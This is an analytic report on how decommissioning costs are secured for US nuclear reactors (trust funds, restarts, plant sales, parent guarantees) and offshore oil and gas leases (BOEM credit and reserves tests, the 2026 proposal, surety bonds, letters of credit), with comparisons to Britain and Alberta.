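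Sixteen of the 28 reactors whose owners sold power at market prices had funding shortfalls, compared with 9 of 67 at regulated utilities. The market-price owners' funds had lost more on average. The rules also let a regulated utility count money that it expects to collect from customers, while a market-price owner must rely on what it already has, the permitted growth and any guarantees.

The crash did more damage because owners had been paying in less. Annual contributions had fallen from an average of $1.5 billion before 2003 to about $562 million in 2008, according to figures from the investment firm Duff and Phelps that the NRC cited. Some owners had fully funded their trusts when they bought the plants, and others had obtained licence extensions that spread payments over more years. Rising share prices had also let owners pay in less, which made the trusts more dependent on the stock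 market.

Most of the shortfalls were gone within four years. By the end of 2012, the funds had grown to $45.7 billion and only four reactors were short, according to the NRC's *Summary Findings Resulting from the Staff Review of the 2013 Decommissioning Funding Status Reports* (2013). The owner of Beaver Valley Unit 1 and Perry provided larger parent guarantees. The funds for Palisades and Point Beach Unit 2 had grown enough to remove the shortfalls by the time the owners reported them. One older shortfall, at Limerick Unit 1 in Pennsylvania, took the owner longer to resolve and required higher customer rates and a guarantee.

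This is a good result, but it didn't test the system hard. All 104 reactors were still operating at the end of 2012, so none of the owners had to start paying for decommissioning while their funds were down. The recovery is therefore better evidence that owners could wait for the market than that they could have paid for decommissioning during the downturn.

Rising stock prices have recently helped the trusts cover decommissioning costs. The investment consultant Callan found that US trusts held $100 billion in 2024, or almost 100 percent of estimated decommissioning costs, up from 82.5 percent in 2022. The S&P 500 index of large US companies returned 58 percent in those two years. Owners paid in $163 million in 2024, less than 1 percent of the roughly $19 billion the funds gained over the two years.

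The funds could lose those gains just as quickly. The S&P 500 fell by 38.6 percent between December 2007 and December 2008. If that happened again and bond prices didn't change, a fund with 59 percent in shares would lose about 23 percent of its value, and the trusts as a group would fall below their 2022 level of funding.

The overall figure also hides differences between owners. Callan put funding at 103.7 percent for investor-owned utilities but 76.4 percent for public ones. A surplus at one company's reactor doesn't help another company with a shortfall.

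### Misuse and permitted diversions

Known misuse of the trusts is small. The NRC's Office of the Inspector General hired the accounting firm Crowe to examine the agency's oversight after inspectors found four violations in 2023 and 2024. Crowe's report for the office, *Assessment of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Decommissioning Trust Fund Oversight* (2025), lists improper spending of $84,000 at Pilgrim in Massachusetts, $63,000 at Indian Point in New York, $62,000 at Oyster Creek in New Jersey and $57,000 at Palisades in Michigan. Holtec Decommissioning International was responsible for all four sites. The total of $266,000 is less than 0.01 percent of the roughly $3.1 billion in those sites' funds at the end of 2024.

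Crowe's findings suggest that the NRC could have missed other violations. The inspectors who found the known ones had no financial training. NRC financial staff focused on whether each fund was large enough and did not review in detail how owners had spent the money. They had a programme of spot checks but rarely used it. Two licences required the owner to notify the NRC before withdrawing money, but agency staff knew of only one of these requirements.

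Crowe also compared actual and estimated costs in 62 annual reports from 2020 to 2024 and found costs above the estimate in 49. Owners gave a reasonable explanation in 38 cases and none in the other 11. Spending ahead of schedule can push one year's costs above the estimate without raising the total, so these figures don't prove that the projects were over budget. Crowe concluded that the NRC's oversight was adequate but needed written procedures, closer reviews of spending and financial training for inspectors. NRC staff had told Crowe that writing procedures would take more effort than it was worth.

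Much larger sums can leave the trusts legally. Owners can apply for exemptions that let them use the money to manage spent fuel or restore the site, although the NRC's required amount covers neither. Crowe found that the agency had no clear written process for reviewing these requests. An exemption may be a sensible use of a surplus, since somebody has to pay for storing spent fuel, but it also removes money that would otherwise cover cost overruns in the radiological work. An owner with few other assets may be unable to replace that money.

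### When a closed plant restarts

The withdrawal rules are written for reactors that stay closed. Palisades closed in what was meant to be a permanent shutdown, and its owner began spending the trust, but the plant returned to operating status in August 2025, according to the NRC's *2025 Decommissioning Funding Status Report for Power Reactor Licensees in Decommissioning*. The owners of two other closed plants, Duane Arnold in Iowa and Three Mile Island Unit 1 (now the Crane Clean Energy Center), also plan to restart them. Crane's owner had planned to keep it in storage until 2075 but now aims to restart it in 2027, according to the state's environmental agency (Pennsylvania DEP, 2025).

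An owner trying to restart a closed plant might be tempted to charge that work to the decommissioning trust. NRC OIG found that Palisades' owner kept withdrawing money after deciding to pursue a restart. The owner told the NRC that it was reimbursing itself for earlier decommissioning work, and gave the dates and amounts. Crowe found no rule requiring owners to provide such details once a plant had switched to restarting, and recommended that they notify the NRC of any withdrawal during a restart. The NRC had already kept separate records of its own work on decommissioning and on the restart, and had used a licence condition to restrict how Palisades could use its trust.

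A successful restart should make the fund safer, because the money has longer to grow before the main decommissioning work begins. At Three Mile Island Unit 1, the trust had $633 million at the end of 2024 against $892 million of remaining work. But if a restart fails after the owner has spent money from the trust, the work would start later and with a smaller fund.

### Selling closed plants to decommissioning companies

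Some companies buy closed nuclear plants to dismantle them at a profit. A closed reactor earns nothing, but its trust fund may be worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and the trust passes to the buyer with the licence. The buyer uses it to pay for the work and generally keeps any money left over. The utility company Entergy sold Vermont Yankee to NorthStar in 2019, Indian Point to Holtec in 2021 and Palisades to Holtec in 2022.

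This gives the buyer a good reason to work quickly and cheaply. A specialist that moves from one plant to the next may also do the work better than a utility that has never dismantled a reactor. But the buyer may not be able to pay for an overrun. Suppose a trust has $500 million, the work is equally likely to cost $400 million or $600 million, and the company that holds the licence has $20 million of its own. The company gains $100 million if the work is cheap and loses only $20 million if it is expensive, so it makes $40 million on average, even though the trust is no larger than the expected cost. If the work is expensive, someone else has to pay the remaining $80 million of the overrun.

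New York and Michigan objected that Holtec had underestimated the costs and that the subsidiaries taking over the licences had little money apart from the trusts. They feared that state residents would end up paying for an overrun. Vermont's agencies supported the sale of Vermont Yankee after NorthStar agreed to provide more financial security.

The NRC approved all three sales. Its rules allow a transfer only if the new holder is qualified, which includes having enough funding for decommissioning. After the sale, the buyer must update its cost estimate every year and add security if the fund is too small. At the end of 2024, all three sites had more than they needed for the remaining radiological work, according to the NRC:

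| Site | Available funds | Remaining cost | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vermont Yankee | $114 million | $72 million | $42 million |
| Indian Point (three units) | $1,661 million | $1,258 million | $403 million |
| Palisades | $569 million | $412 million | $157 million |

These margins support the NRC's judgement so far, but the cost figures come from the buyers and leave out spent fuel. The annual reports should reveal an overrun while there is still money in the fund. But the reports don't solve the states' problem, because a company with no other assets cannot add security when the NRC demands it. The seller is generally no longer responsible to the NRC once the licence has passed to the buyer, whereas the former owner of an offshore lease remains liable for facilities it built.

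The NRC can ask for further financial safeguards when it approves a license transfer. When Vistra took over Beaver Valley and two other plants, it had to take on an agreement to provide up to $400 million if its new subsidiary needed money, according to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation*. The NRC also required Vistra's operating company to send it a copy of any application to move large power-generating assets to affiliates. This would warn the NRC if a parent tried to strip assets from the company responsible for the clean-up, but it does not let the NRC block the move.

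A buyer can also replace the seller's security with cash. In March 2025, GE Hitachi transferred two small closed reactors at Vallecitos in California to NorthStar. The reactors had about $24 million of decommissioning work left. GE got back its surety bonds, and NorthStar's funding came from cash in a bank trust account.

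## Credit and asset-value tests for offshore security

Offshore, BOEM demands supplemental financial assurance on top of the base bond only if a company and its lease both fail certain tests.

The current tests come from BOEM's *Risk Management and Financial Assurance for OCS Lease and Grant Obligations* (2024), the rule that Interior now proposes to loosen. A leaseholder is exempt if it or a co-owner of the lease has an investment-grade credit rating (BBB- or better from S&P, or the equivalent from another recognised agency). If no owner has such a rating, the lease is still exempt when its proved oil and gas reserves are worth at least three times the cost of decommissioning it.

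The public avoids paying for the clean-up if the company survives to do it, or if the company fails and another takes over both the lease and the clean-up. The credit test addresses the first possibility, and the asset-value test addresses the second.

The credit test exempts far more than the reserves test. Interior estimated in the Federal Register that owners rated below BBB- are responsible for only $9.67 billion of the roughly $41 billion in total clean-up costs. The reserves test exempts another $2.66 billion, so BOEM would hold about $7 billion of supplemental security if it fully enforced the 2024 rule.

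### The credit-rating test

Between 1997 and 2024, the regulations listed five criteria: financial capacity, projected financial strength, business stability, reliability in meeting obligations, and record of compliance. The regulations didn't specify how to weight them. In practice, the regulator relied mainly on net worth, the difference between a company's assets and its debts.

Interior objected to this approach because net worth reflects a company's past, while its finances can deteriorate quickly. Rating agencies also consider cash flow, debt and the outlook for oil prices, so a rating should give earlier warning. Interior also found no correlation between a company's years in operation and its financial stability.

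BOEM accepts only a rating of the company as a whole. An agency may rate a particular bond higher than the company because the company has pledged assets to the bond's buyers, but those assets would not help pay for clean-up. If two agencies rate a company differently, BOEM uses the higher rating.

A company without a credit rating can ask BOEM for a proxy rating based on its audited accounts, which may be up to two years old. API and LMOGA (2026), trade associations that represent many of the largest offshore producers, don't oppose proxy ratings, but they know of no tool that consistently matches the ratings given by rating agencies.

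The new test also leaves out a company's compliance record. Bud's Offshore Energy (2026), an industry blog, argues that safety and compliance are closely tied to financial performance and should count. This seems plausible, since a company that is short of cash may neglect maintenance before the shortage appears in its accounts. However, a safety record is hard to turn into a clear threshold, and the old criteria never set one.

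### The 3-to-1 reserves test

A lease that passes the reserves test needs no supplemental security, even if its owner is close to bankruptcy. BOEM expects that another company would probably buy a lease with such valuable reserves and take on the clean-up.

Let R be the revenue from the lease's remaining reserves, C the cost of producing them and D the cost of decommissioning. Ignoring tax and the timing of payments, the ratio is

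(R − C) / D.

Suppose that R is $500 million, C is $200 million and D is $100 million. The reserves are worth $300 million, three times the clean-up cost, so the lease is exempt. If the price of oil then falls by 40 percent, revenue drops to $300 million. The owner still needs roughly the same crews, boats and maintenance, so costs stay at $200 million and the reserves are worth only $100 million. Their value has fallen by 67 percent, from three times the clean-up cost to an amount equal to it, so a buyer would have nothing left after paying for clean-up.

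The size of the drop depends on the lease's operating costs. Each of these leases has a $100 million clean-up cost and starts at exactly 3 to 1:

| Lease | Revenue | Operating costs | Ratio | Value after a 40% price fall | New ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-cost | $350 million | $50 million | 3 | $160 million | 1.6 |
| Middle | $500 million | $200 million | 3 | $100 million | 1 |
| High-cost | $1,000 million | $700 million | 3 | −$100 million | Below 0 |

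The owner of the high-cost lease would stop producing rather than lose $100 million, but it would have nothing to sell. Old fields often resemble this lease because their output has declined while their platforms still need staff and repairs. A 3-to-1 ratio therefore gives the least protection on the kind of lease closest to needing decommissioning.

Interior believes that a lease at 3 to 1 would most likely stay viable and attractive to buyers through a price fall like the one from late 2014 to early 2016. Smith (2026) reports in *Comments on Proposed Changes to Financial Strength Rules* that oil averaged more than $100 a barrel from 2011 to 2014 and dropped below $50 in 2015. If the price halves and does not recover, a lease that starts at 3 to 1 keeps a ratio of at least 1 only if its remaining operating costs are no higher than its clean-up cost. The middle lease in the table would fall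 to 0.5.

Interior may still be right about many leases. Contractors usually charge less in a slump, and a buyer that expects prices to recover will pay more than the current price would justify. The test also counts only proved reserves, and a buyer may value unproved oil too. But these points apply least to an old lease with only a few years of production left.

Smith, a consultant who retired from BOEM, doubts that buyers would appear. He points out that BOEM has published no statistics on how often another company takes over such leases after an owner fails. He also argues that an insolvent company's leases are probably not covering their operating costs. That goes too far in many cases, because a company can go bankrupt from its debts while its leases still make money, and a buyer in a bankruptcy sale need not take on those debts. His complaint about the missing statistics is stronger,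 and BOEM could address it by listing the failed companies' leases that had a ratio above 3 and counting how many found a buyer.

The ratio also depends on the accuracy of two estimates, the value of the reserves and the cost of clean-up. Smith notes that Shell, El Paso and Stone Energy all had to make large cuts to their reserve estimates, and that companies have an incentive to exaggerate if a higher figure saves them the cost of a bond. BOEM requires companies to use the Securities and Exchange Commission's definition of proved reserves, which limits how much they can exaggerate. Smith also cites studies for BSEE in which engineering, management and other clean-up expenses that companies don't have to report came to 10 to 20 percent of the total. If the true clean-up cost of a lease with $300 million of reserves is $120 million rather than $100 million, its ratio is 2.5 rather than 3 and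 it should not be exempt.

### Why the demand can come at a bad time

A fall in oil prices can make a company fail both tests at once, because it reduces the value of the reserves and weakens the company's credit. BOEM would then demand security just as the company's income drops.

Suppose the middle lease has ten years of production left. Before the price fall, it brings in $50 million a year and costs $20 million to run, leaving $30 million. After the fall, only $10 million is left. At an average premium of about 8 percent, a $100 million bond would cost $8 million a year, most of that $10 million. If the surety also required half the bond as cash collateral, the company would have to find $50 million, or five years of the lease's reduced earnings.

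Interior acknowledges that an official demand letter may also trigger clauses in a company's loans or existing bonds. Its 2026 proposal would therefore let a company offer a payment schedule first. If BOEM accepted the schedule, it would not send the letter.

Interior also lets existing leaseholders post security in thirds, with the last third due 36 months after the demand. This schedule applies to demands that BOEM makes in the first three years after the rule takes effect. It makes the cost easier to bear, but a company that receives a $90 million demand and goes bankrupt 18 months later may have posted only $30 million.

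A company can also delay providing security by appealing. Smith describes an operator in California that, over 20 years, appealed against orders for more security. In 2020 it declared itself insolvent and abandoned two platforms, Hogan and Houchin. During settlement talks, it had offered reserve estimates that BOEM did not find credible.

The 2024 rule tried to prevent this by requiring a company to post a bond for the full amount if it wanted to suspend BOEM's demand during an appeal. Interior now proposes to drop the requirement because it could tie up a company's capital for years even if the company eventually won. Smith replies that the burden is small, since only five of the 1,449 appeals that Interior's appeals board received over five years concerned BOEM's financial assurance decisions. That also means few companies would take advantage of the change in a normal year. But companies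 that expect to run out of money have the most to gain from delay, and there would be more of them after a price crash.

The timing problem is much less serious when a field declines slowly. If reserves worth $400 million gradually run down, the ratio reaches 3 while the owner still expects $300 million from the lease, so the owner can buy a $100 million bond while earnings are healthy. The 3-to-1 test therefore gives fairly early warning of depletion but poor warning of a sudden fall in prices.

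### Asset-value triggers in Britain and Alberta

Other regulators and companies use asset-value triggers, which require security when an asset's value falls below a set multiple of its clean-up cost. In Britain, the Petroleum Act 1998 lets the government hold a field's current and some former owners jointly liable for decommissioning. The companies protect themselves from one another with decommissioning security agreements. These require each owner to provide security, often a letter of credit or cash in a trust, as the field's remaining value approaches its clean-up cost.

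The parties usually recalculate the amount every year. A typical formula is

kD − V,

where D is the clean-up cost, V is the field's remaining value and k is a safety factor that the parties negotiate. If the result is negative, the owner posts nothing. Here is how that compares with the US test for an owner without an investment-grade rating, using a clean-up cost of $100 million and an illustrative k of 1.5:

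| Remaining value | Security under the US test | Security under the British formula |
|---|---|---|
| $300 million | None | None |
| $290 million | $100 million | None |
| $150 million | $100 million | None |
| $100 million | $100 million | $50 million |
| $50 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| None | $100 million | $150 million |

Under the US test, the owner must provide the full amount as soon as the ratio drops below 3. The British formula is easier on the owner because the security builds up gradually, but it starts much later. If the price of oil falls by 40 percent in a year, the value of the middle lease drops from $300 million to $100 million, and under the British formula its owner suddenly has to provide $50 million. That is half of what BOEM would require, but still equal to five years of the lease's reduced earnings if the owner has to put up cash.

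Another advantage of the British system is that the people checking the numbers are often co-owners or former owners, who would have to pay if the security were too small. They have a stronger reason than a regulator does to challenge an optimistic reserve estimate, and they often know the field well.

Alberta's former Licensee Liability Rating programme shows the danger of waiting too long to require security. Every month, the Alberta Energy Regulator compared each company's estimated assets with its estimated clean-up liabilities. If the assets were worth less than the liabilities, the company had to post a deposit for the difference. A company with $90 million of assets and $100 million of liabilities would have to deposit only $10 million. If its assets then became worthless, the other $90 million of clean-up would be unsecured.

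The asset figure was also unreliable. The regulator based it on a company's recent production and an industry-average profit per barrel, so a company with unusually high costs was credited with profits it never made. Because the average covered several past years, it could stay high after prices had fallen. The ratio ignored debts to banks, although a heavily indebted company has less money for clean-up.

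Redwater Energy, a small Alberta producer, went into receivership in 2015. Its ratio dropped below 1 only afterwards, so the regulator never required a deposit. In 2018 Sequoia Resources told the regulator that it was about to shut down and could not clean up almost 4,000 wells, pipelines and other facilities. The regulator admitted that the case exposed a gap in its system. Alberta has since replaced the ratio with a broader assessment of each company's finances and record.

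The US test avoids some of these problems. Its threshold is three times as high, it applies to each lease separately, and it uses the lease's own reserves rather than an industry average. Ignoring debt also makes more sense in the US test, which measures whether somebody would buy the lease rather than whether its owner can pay. But both tests rely on estimates that can lag behind the market. The Securities and Exchange Commission's rules value proved reserves at the average price over the previous 12 months, so a lease could keep its exemption for months after prices crash.

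### From waivers to the 2026 proposal

For years, BOEM and its predecessor waived supplemental security for companies that passed financial tests, so no bond covered most of the clean-up. The Interior Department began to reconsider in 2014, when it asked for comments on the risks from ageing platforms, deepwater decommissioning and the changing mix of companies offshore.

BOEM tried to end the waivers with new guidance that took effect in September 2016. Under the guidance, a company could use its own financial strength to cover obligations only up to 10 percent of its tangible net worth, and had to provide security for the rest. BOEM suspended most of the guidance in 2017, after a change of administration, and formally withdrew it in February 2020.

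In October 2020, Interior proposed using credit ratings and reserves instead of net worth. It also proposed waiving security for a company if a former owner of its lease was financially strong. It never finalised those parts of the proposal. After another change of administration, Interior kept the ratings and the reserves test but dropped the waiver based on former owners. The Interior Department (2024) presented the resulting rule as an update to 20-year-old regulations.

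The lawsuit against the rule began in a federal court in Louisiana in June 2024, shortly before the rule took effect. In March 2025 the court refused to block the rule while the case continued, according to API and LMOGA. In April, after another change of administration, the government and the plaintiffs jointly asked the court to pause the case, and it agreed the same day. Interior announced in May 2025 that it would revise the rule, according to the law firm Liskow. The 2024 rule therefore remained in effect, but BOEM had not demanded the new security.

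The March 2026 proposal would lower the rating threshold from BBB- to BB-, which is three steps lower and below investment grade. It would also count former owners' ratings and use the P50 cost estimate instead of the higher P70 estimate. The reserves test would stay at 3 to 1, although Interior asked for comments on whether that ratio is still appropriate. More leases would pass the test with the lower cost estimate. For example, a lease with $300 million of reserves would become exempt if its clean-up estimate fell from $120 million to $100 million, because its ratio would rise from 2.5 to 3.

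Interior estimates that BOEM would require $798 million in security under the proposal, instead of $7 billion. Counting former owners would remove 81 percent of the $7 billion, the lower rating threshold 5 percent, and the P50 estimate 3 percent. These effects overlap because the lower threshold would also apply to former owners, so one rated only BB- could excuse a current owner from posting security.

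The comment period ended on May 15, 2026, according to BOEM's *Financial Assurance Requirements for the Offshore Oil and Gas Industry*. Interior does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December. The Louisiana claims were still pending in May.

The industry is divided over the proposal. API and LMOGA want BOEM to keep the P70 estimate and drop the provision on former owners, who include many of their members. IPAA (2026), writing with several other associations on behalf of independent producers, supports the proposal and argues that the 2024 rule would have devastated the finances of most independents. It also questions whether BOEM has the authority to impose such large requirements, because no statute explicitly mentions supplemental security.

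IPAA is right that taxpayers have paid very little for offshore decommissioning since the 1940s, and that Interior never put a dollar value on the benefits of the 2024 rule. But that payment record comes from a period when more leases had a large oil company among their current or former owners. Interior reports that losses from bankruptcies have risen recently because some leases have no former owner to turn to. It has not yet estimated how much the 2026 proposal as a whole would increase the public's risk, and says it will work on this for the final rule.

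Environmental groups say the proposal shifts clean-up costs from companies to taxpayers, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Interior proposes rollback of Biden-era offshore financial assurance rule* (2026). The article reports that more than 2,700 wells in the Gulf are overdue for clean-up. Danenberger (2026), a former federal offshore regulator, asked Interior to settle the legal limits of former owners' liability before it relaxes the security requirements.

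### What one-year default rates can show

Interior's case for the lower threshold rests mainly on how often rated companies have failed to meet their financial obligations within a year. It used these long-run averages from S&P:

| Rating | Average one-year default rate | Period |
|---|---|---|
| BBB- | 0.21% | 1981–2024 |
| BB+ | 0.27% | 1981–2024 |
| BB | 0.44% | 1981–2024 |
| BB- | 0.87% | 1981–2024 |
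| B- | 8.73% | 1981–2020 |

The default rate at BB- is about four times the rate at BBB-, but it is still below 1 percent, and Interior considers the increase acceptable. Companies rated BB+, BB or BB- would owe about $327 million of the security that the 2024 rule requires. Interior multiplied each rating's share of that amount by its default rate and got an expected loss of about $1.6 million a year. Exempting these companies would save them $13.7 million a year in premiums.

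Interior also looked at past bankruptcies of oil and gas companies and found only two BB-rated companies that had gone bankrupt within a year of losing that rating. Both reorganised without giving up their clean-up obligations. A company can therefore default on its debts and still decommission its platforms, but two cases are too few to show how often that happens.

Interior's 0.87 percent default rate for BB- companies may be less certain than it looks. Interior previously used 1.21 percent, the average for 1981 to 2020. Even if no BB- company had defaulted in the next four years, a simple average of the annual rates would have fallen only to 1.10 percent, so the drop to 0.87 percent probably also reflects a change in the data or the method. At 1.21 percent, the expected loss would still be only about $1.9 million a year, so using the older rate wouldn't overturn Interior's comparison.

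Interior's figures imply that companies in the BB range would pay annual premiums of about 4.2 percent of the amount secured, against an expected loss of about 0.5 percent. Part of the difference must cover the sureties' expenses and profit. Sureties also have to hold capital for a bad year in which many oil companies fail together. They cannot learn much about how bad that year could be from an average that includes good years and many other industries. The taxpayer takes on the risk of such a year when BOEM drops the bond.

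Smith's main objection is that one year is too short. Over 20 years at a constant annual default rate, a company's chance of defaulting would be about 4 percent at BBB- and 16 percent at BB-. This assumes that its rating never changes, but the rating may well fall as its fields run down. At B-, its annual chance of default would be about ten times as high as at BB-.

Smith puts the chance that a BB- company defaults within three years at 12.5 to 13 percent, but he gives no source. If Interior's one-year rate stayed constant, the three-year rate would be about 2.6 percent. Downgrades would raise that figure, but probably not by enough to explain the fivefold difference.

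Interior responds that it reviews companies' finances at least once a year. BOEM also follows rating changes, quarterly reports and the news, and it can demand security at any time. On this view, each exemption lasts only until the next review, so the one-year rate is the right measure even if the clean-up is decades away.

This would be a good answer if BOEM could reliably get the security within a year of a downgrade. But a company that has just lost its BB- rating may struggle to find a surety. It could also appeal, or have up to three years to post the full amount. To judge whether the lower threshold is safe, Interior would need to know how long oil companies usually last after losing a BB- rating and how long BOEM takes to collect a bond.

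## Surety bonds, guarantees and letters of credit

An offshore company that fails BOEM's tests usually has to get a third party to back its clean-up, typically with a surety bond. Reactor owners tend to use bonds and guarantees to cover any shortfall in their trust funds.

### Surety bonds

A surety guarantees the operator's clean-up in return for a yearly premium, and the operator must repay the surety for any loss. W&T Offshore, an independent oil producer in the Gulf, had $463.3 million of bonds outstanding at the end of 2024, for decommissioning and some other obligations. It paid $7.5 million for them that year, or 1.6 percent of the amount secured. That rate is well below the average premium of about 8 percent implied by BOEM's estimates. BOEM may have expected sureties to charge more because of the weaker companies and the large volume of new bonds under the 2024 rule.

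At 1.6 percent a year, a surety would need about 60 years of premiums to pay for one full loss. It can charge so little only if defaults are very rare or if it expects to recover most of its money from the operator. Indemnity agreements therefore often let the surety demand collateral years after issuing the bond. A $50 million bond at W&T's average rate costs $0.8 million a year, but if the surety demands full cash collateral, the operator must also post $50 million. Giving the regulator the cash directly would then have been cheaper.

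To collect on an offshore bond, BOEM tells the operator and the surety in writing why it is calling the bond and how much it is demanding. They can avoid forfeiture by bringing the lease into compliance. BOEM doesn't have to pursue the other co-owners first, but a surety that disputes the default can still delay payment.

A surety that no longer wants the risk can ask BOEM to end its period of liability, and BOEM does so within 90 days. The operator must then post a replacement if it still has work to do. If it fails to, the old surety remains responsible for obligations that had already accrued, according to CustomsMobile's copy of an earlier version of the offshore regulations. For example, a surety whose liability period ends in June is still liable for a well drilled in May, but not for one drilled the following year. Under the same rules, BOEM can also fine an operator that fails to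 replace its security, ask for a halt to production or begin cancelling the lease. Halting production or cancelling the lease is awkward because it cuts off the income that would pay for clean-up.

Replacing a bond is routine as long as other sureties are willing to take the risk. W&T Offshore, for example, submitted eight bonds from three sureties, worth about $25.6 million in total, to replace a $25 million bond from a fourth. The old bond was to end only when BOEM accepted the new ones. Bonds also end when the work is done. In May 2026, BOEM cancelled a $1.46 million W&T bond two days after the date of the request, because BSEE had estimated the lease's remaining clean-up cost at zero (BOEM 2026).

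The NRC is stricter with sureties that want to end a bond. A reactor owner's bond must renew automatically unless the surety gives notice at least 90 days before the renewal date. If the owner has not found an acceptable replacement within 30 days of the notice, the surety must pay the full face amount into a decommissioning trust before the bond expires. The NRC doesn't have to prove that the owner has defaulted.

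Under this rule, a surety that withdraws its bond must pay the full amount unless another surety takes over. Once an owner is clearly in trouble, no other surety will do so, which gives the existing one a reason to leave early. An early departure warns the regulator, but an owner with several sureties could lose them all quickly as each tries to get out before the others.

### Letters of credit

A letter of credit is faster to collect than a bond because the bank usually pays within days and doesn't investigate whether the operator really defaulted. The operator pays a fee and can generally borrow less. In mid-2026, W&T Offshore (2026) had a $50 million limit on its bank credit line and $6.6 million of letters of credit outstanding, which left $43.4 million to borrow. Replacing even a tenth of its 2024 bonds with letters of credit would have taken more than the remaining credit.

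Letters of credit have expiry dates, and a bank can decline to renew one for a customer in difficulty. A regulator that doesn't draw on the letter before it expires gets nothing. The NRC deals with this by requiring the same renewal and automatic payment terms for letters of credit as for bonds. Its rule on spent-fuel storage, for example, counts both as a "surety method" (FindLaw's copy).

### The NRC's tests for parent guarantees

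A parent company can guarantee a reactor's decommissioning costs if it passes either of two tests in eCFR's *Appendix A to Part 30*:

| Requirement | Test based on accounts | Test based on a bond rating |
|---|---|---|
| Financial health | Two of the three ratios below | Latest unsecured bonds rated BBB- or better by S&P, or Baa3 or better by Moody's |
| Size | Net working capital and tangible net worth each at least 6 times the guarantee | Total net worth at least 6 times the guarantee |
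| Minimum tangible net worth | $21 million | $21 million |
| Assets in the United States | At least 90% of all assets, or 6 times the guarantee | Same |

The three ratios are:

- total liabilities / net worth, which must be below 2
- (net income + depreciation, depletion and amortization) / total liabilities, which must be above 0.1
- current assets / current liabilities, which must be above 1.5

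The first ratio limits debt, the second compares a rough measure of yearly cash flow with debt, and the third measures whether the parent can pay its bills over the next year. Suppose a parent has $3 billion of liabilities, $2 billion of net worth, $200 million of net income and $150 million of depreciation. Its first ratio is 1.5 and its second is about 0.12, so it passes this part on those two ratios even if its current assets barely cover its current liabilities. But its net working capital (current assets minus current liabilities) must still be six times the guarantee. Power companies often have little working capital, so the rating test is probably easier for many of them.

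The rating test is also looser about which assets count. To guarantee $400 million, a parent with a BBB rating needs a net worth of $2.4 billion, but all except $21 million of it could be intangible assets such as goodwill, the amount a company pays for a business beyond the value of its separate assets. Goodwill can be written off in a bad year and cannot be used to pay for dismantling. Both tests exclude the book value of the nuclear plant, which is sensible because a closed reactor is worth little when the guarantee is needed.

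The parent must pass the test again every year. An independent accountant checks the figures against the audited accounts and considers whether any off-balance-sheet transactions could weaken the parent's ability to pay. If the parent fails, the reactor's owner must tell the NRC within 90 days of the end of the financial year and provide other security within 120 days. If a parent whose financial year ends in December got into trouble in January 2027, the failure might first show in its year-end accounts, and the other security would be due at the end of April 2028, more than a year after the trouble began.

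A guarantor's cancellation takes effect no sooner than 120 days after the owner and the NRC receive notice. If the owner has not replaced the guarantee within 90 days, the guarantor must provide the replacement itself. The guarantee stays in force until the NRC accepts new security or ends the licence.

To collect on a parent company's guarantee, the NRC can order the parent to pay into a standby trust, which must exist before the parent submits the guarantee. If the parent enters bankruptcy or admits that it cannot pay its debts, the NRC can declare the whole amount due immediately, but its claim is then against a company that cannot pay everything it owes. The eCFR text also requires the parent to report immediately if it, the reactor's owner or certain affiliates file for bankruptcy. If an affiliate files before the parent does, the report could be more useful, because the parent may still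 have money.

The NRC has also considered replacing bond ratings in its guarantee rules with a broader standard of creditworthiness. Under the standard described in an NRC document on the proposal, a guarantor would need adequate capacity to pay the guaranteed amount in full and on time. The regulation still used ratings in August 2026. A rating is easier to check, although rating agencies can be slow to downgrade a company.

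### The guarantee for Fermi 1

A parent company's guarantee can cover most of the remaining cost of decommissioning a reactor. Fermi 1, a small experimental reactor in Michigan that closed in 1972, had $3.1 million in its trust at the end of 2024 and $27.5 million of radiological work remaining, according to the NRC's *2025 Decommissioning Funding Status Report Table 2* (2025). DTE Energy, the parent of the utility that owns the reactor, covers the $24.4 million gap with a $35 million guarantee.

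The trust would pay for only 11 percent of the work, so the guarantee is the main source of funding. The guarantee exceeds the remaining cost by $10.6 million, enough to cover a cost overrun of almost 40 percent. Under the rating test, DTE Energy would need a net worth of at least $210 million, which is a small amount for a large utility group.

The arrangement is reasonable for a bill of this size, and it spares the owner from setting aside cash until the work ends, which the owner expects in 2032. It would be much riskier for a reactor that cost $1 billion to decommission, because DTE Energy gets much of its income from the utility whose obligation it guarantees. A problem that stopped the utility from paying that much would probably hurt DTE Energy badly too.

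### Guarantees offshore

BOEM judges a guarantor only on its credit rating, or on a proxy rating based on its accounts. Valuable reserves can exempt a lease from supplemental security, but they can't qualify a guarantor, because a guarantor may have to pay within weeks and oil under the seabed can take years to turn into cash.

Under a 2024 rule, a guarantor can limit its guarantee to a stated amount or obligation, according to BOEM's guidance. Before that, a guarantor generally had to back all the obligations on a lease, including those of unrelated co-owners. The parent of a company with a 25 percent share of a $100 million clean-up can now guarantee just $25 million. More companies will probably be willing to give guarantees on these terms, but BOEM has to make sure that no obligation is left out, such as the pipeline when one guarantor covers the wells and another the platform.

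A third-party guarantor agrees in advance not to challenge BOEM's finding of default and to remedy the default, according to the version of the regulation in FindLaw's *Using a third-party guarantee instead of a bond*. Collecting from a guarantor should therefore be quicker than collecting from a surety that disputes a claim, provided the guarantor still has the money.

### Bonds that protect both the government and a former owner

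The buyer of an old lease may have to provide security to both BOEM and the seller, which remains liable for the existing wells and platforms if the buyer fails. According to IPAA (2026), the seller can either ask for the highest price or accept less cash and require security from the buyer. W&T provided some of its bonds under such purchase agreements.

A dual-obligee bond names both the government and the former owner as beneficiaries. Suppose the buyer of some offshore wells posts a $50 million dual-obligee bond and then fails, and the clean-up costs $60 million. If the former owner does the work, it can claim the $50 million and pays the remaining $10 million. If the former owner has failed too, the government can claim the $50 million instead. Two separate $50 million bonds would cost the buyer twice as much in premiums to cover the same clean-up.

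The drawback is that both beneficiaries depend on the same money. If the former owner draws $30 million to plug some of the wells and then goes bankrupt, the government has only $20 million left for everything else. The bond should therefore specify who can claim first and for what work. The 2026 proposal in the Federal Register would explicitly add dual-obligee instruments to the security that BOEM accepts. But it would also exempt most leases with a financially strong former owner from supplemental security, so those former owners would have to negotiate their own protection.

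### W&T Offshore's dispute with its sureties

In 2024, several of W&T's sureties demanded collateral for bonds they had already issued. W&T Offshore gave these figures in its accounts for that year:

| Surety | Bonds issued | Collateral demanded |
|---|---|---|
| Endurance and Lexon (both part of Sompo) | $55.0 million | $55.0 million |
| U.S. Specialty | $111.0 million | $23.0 million |
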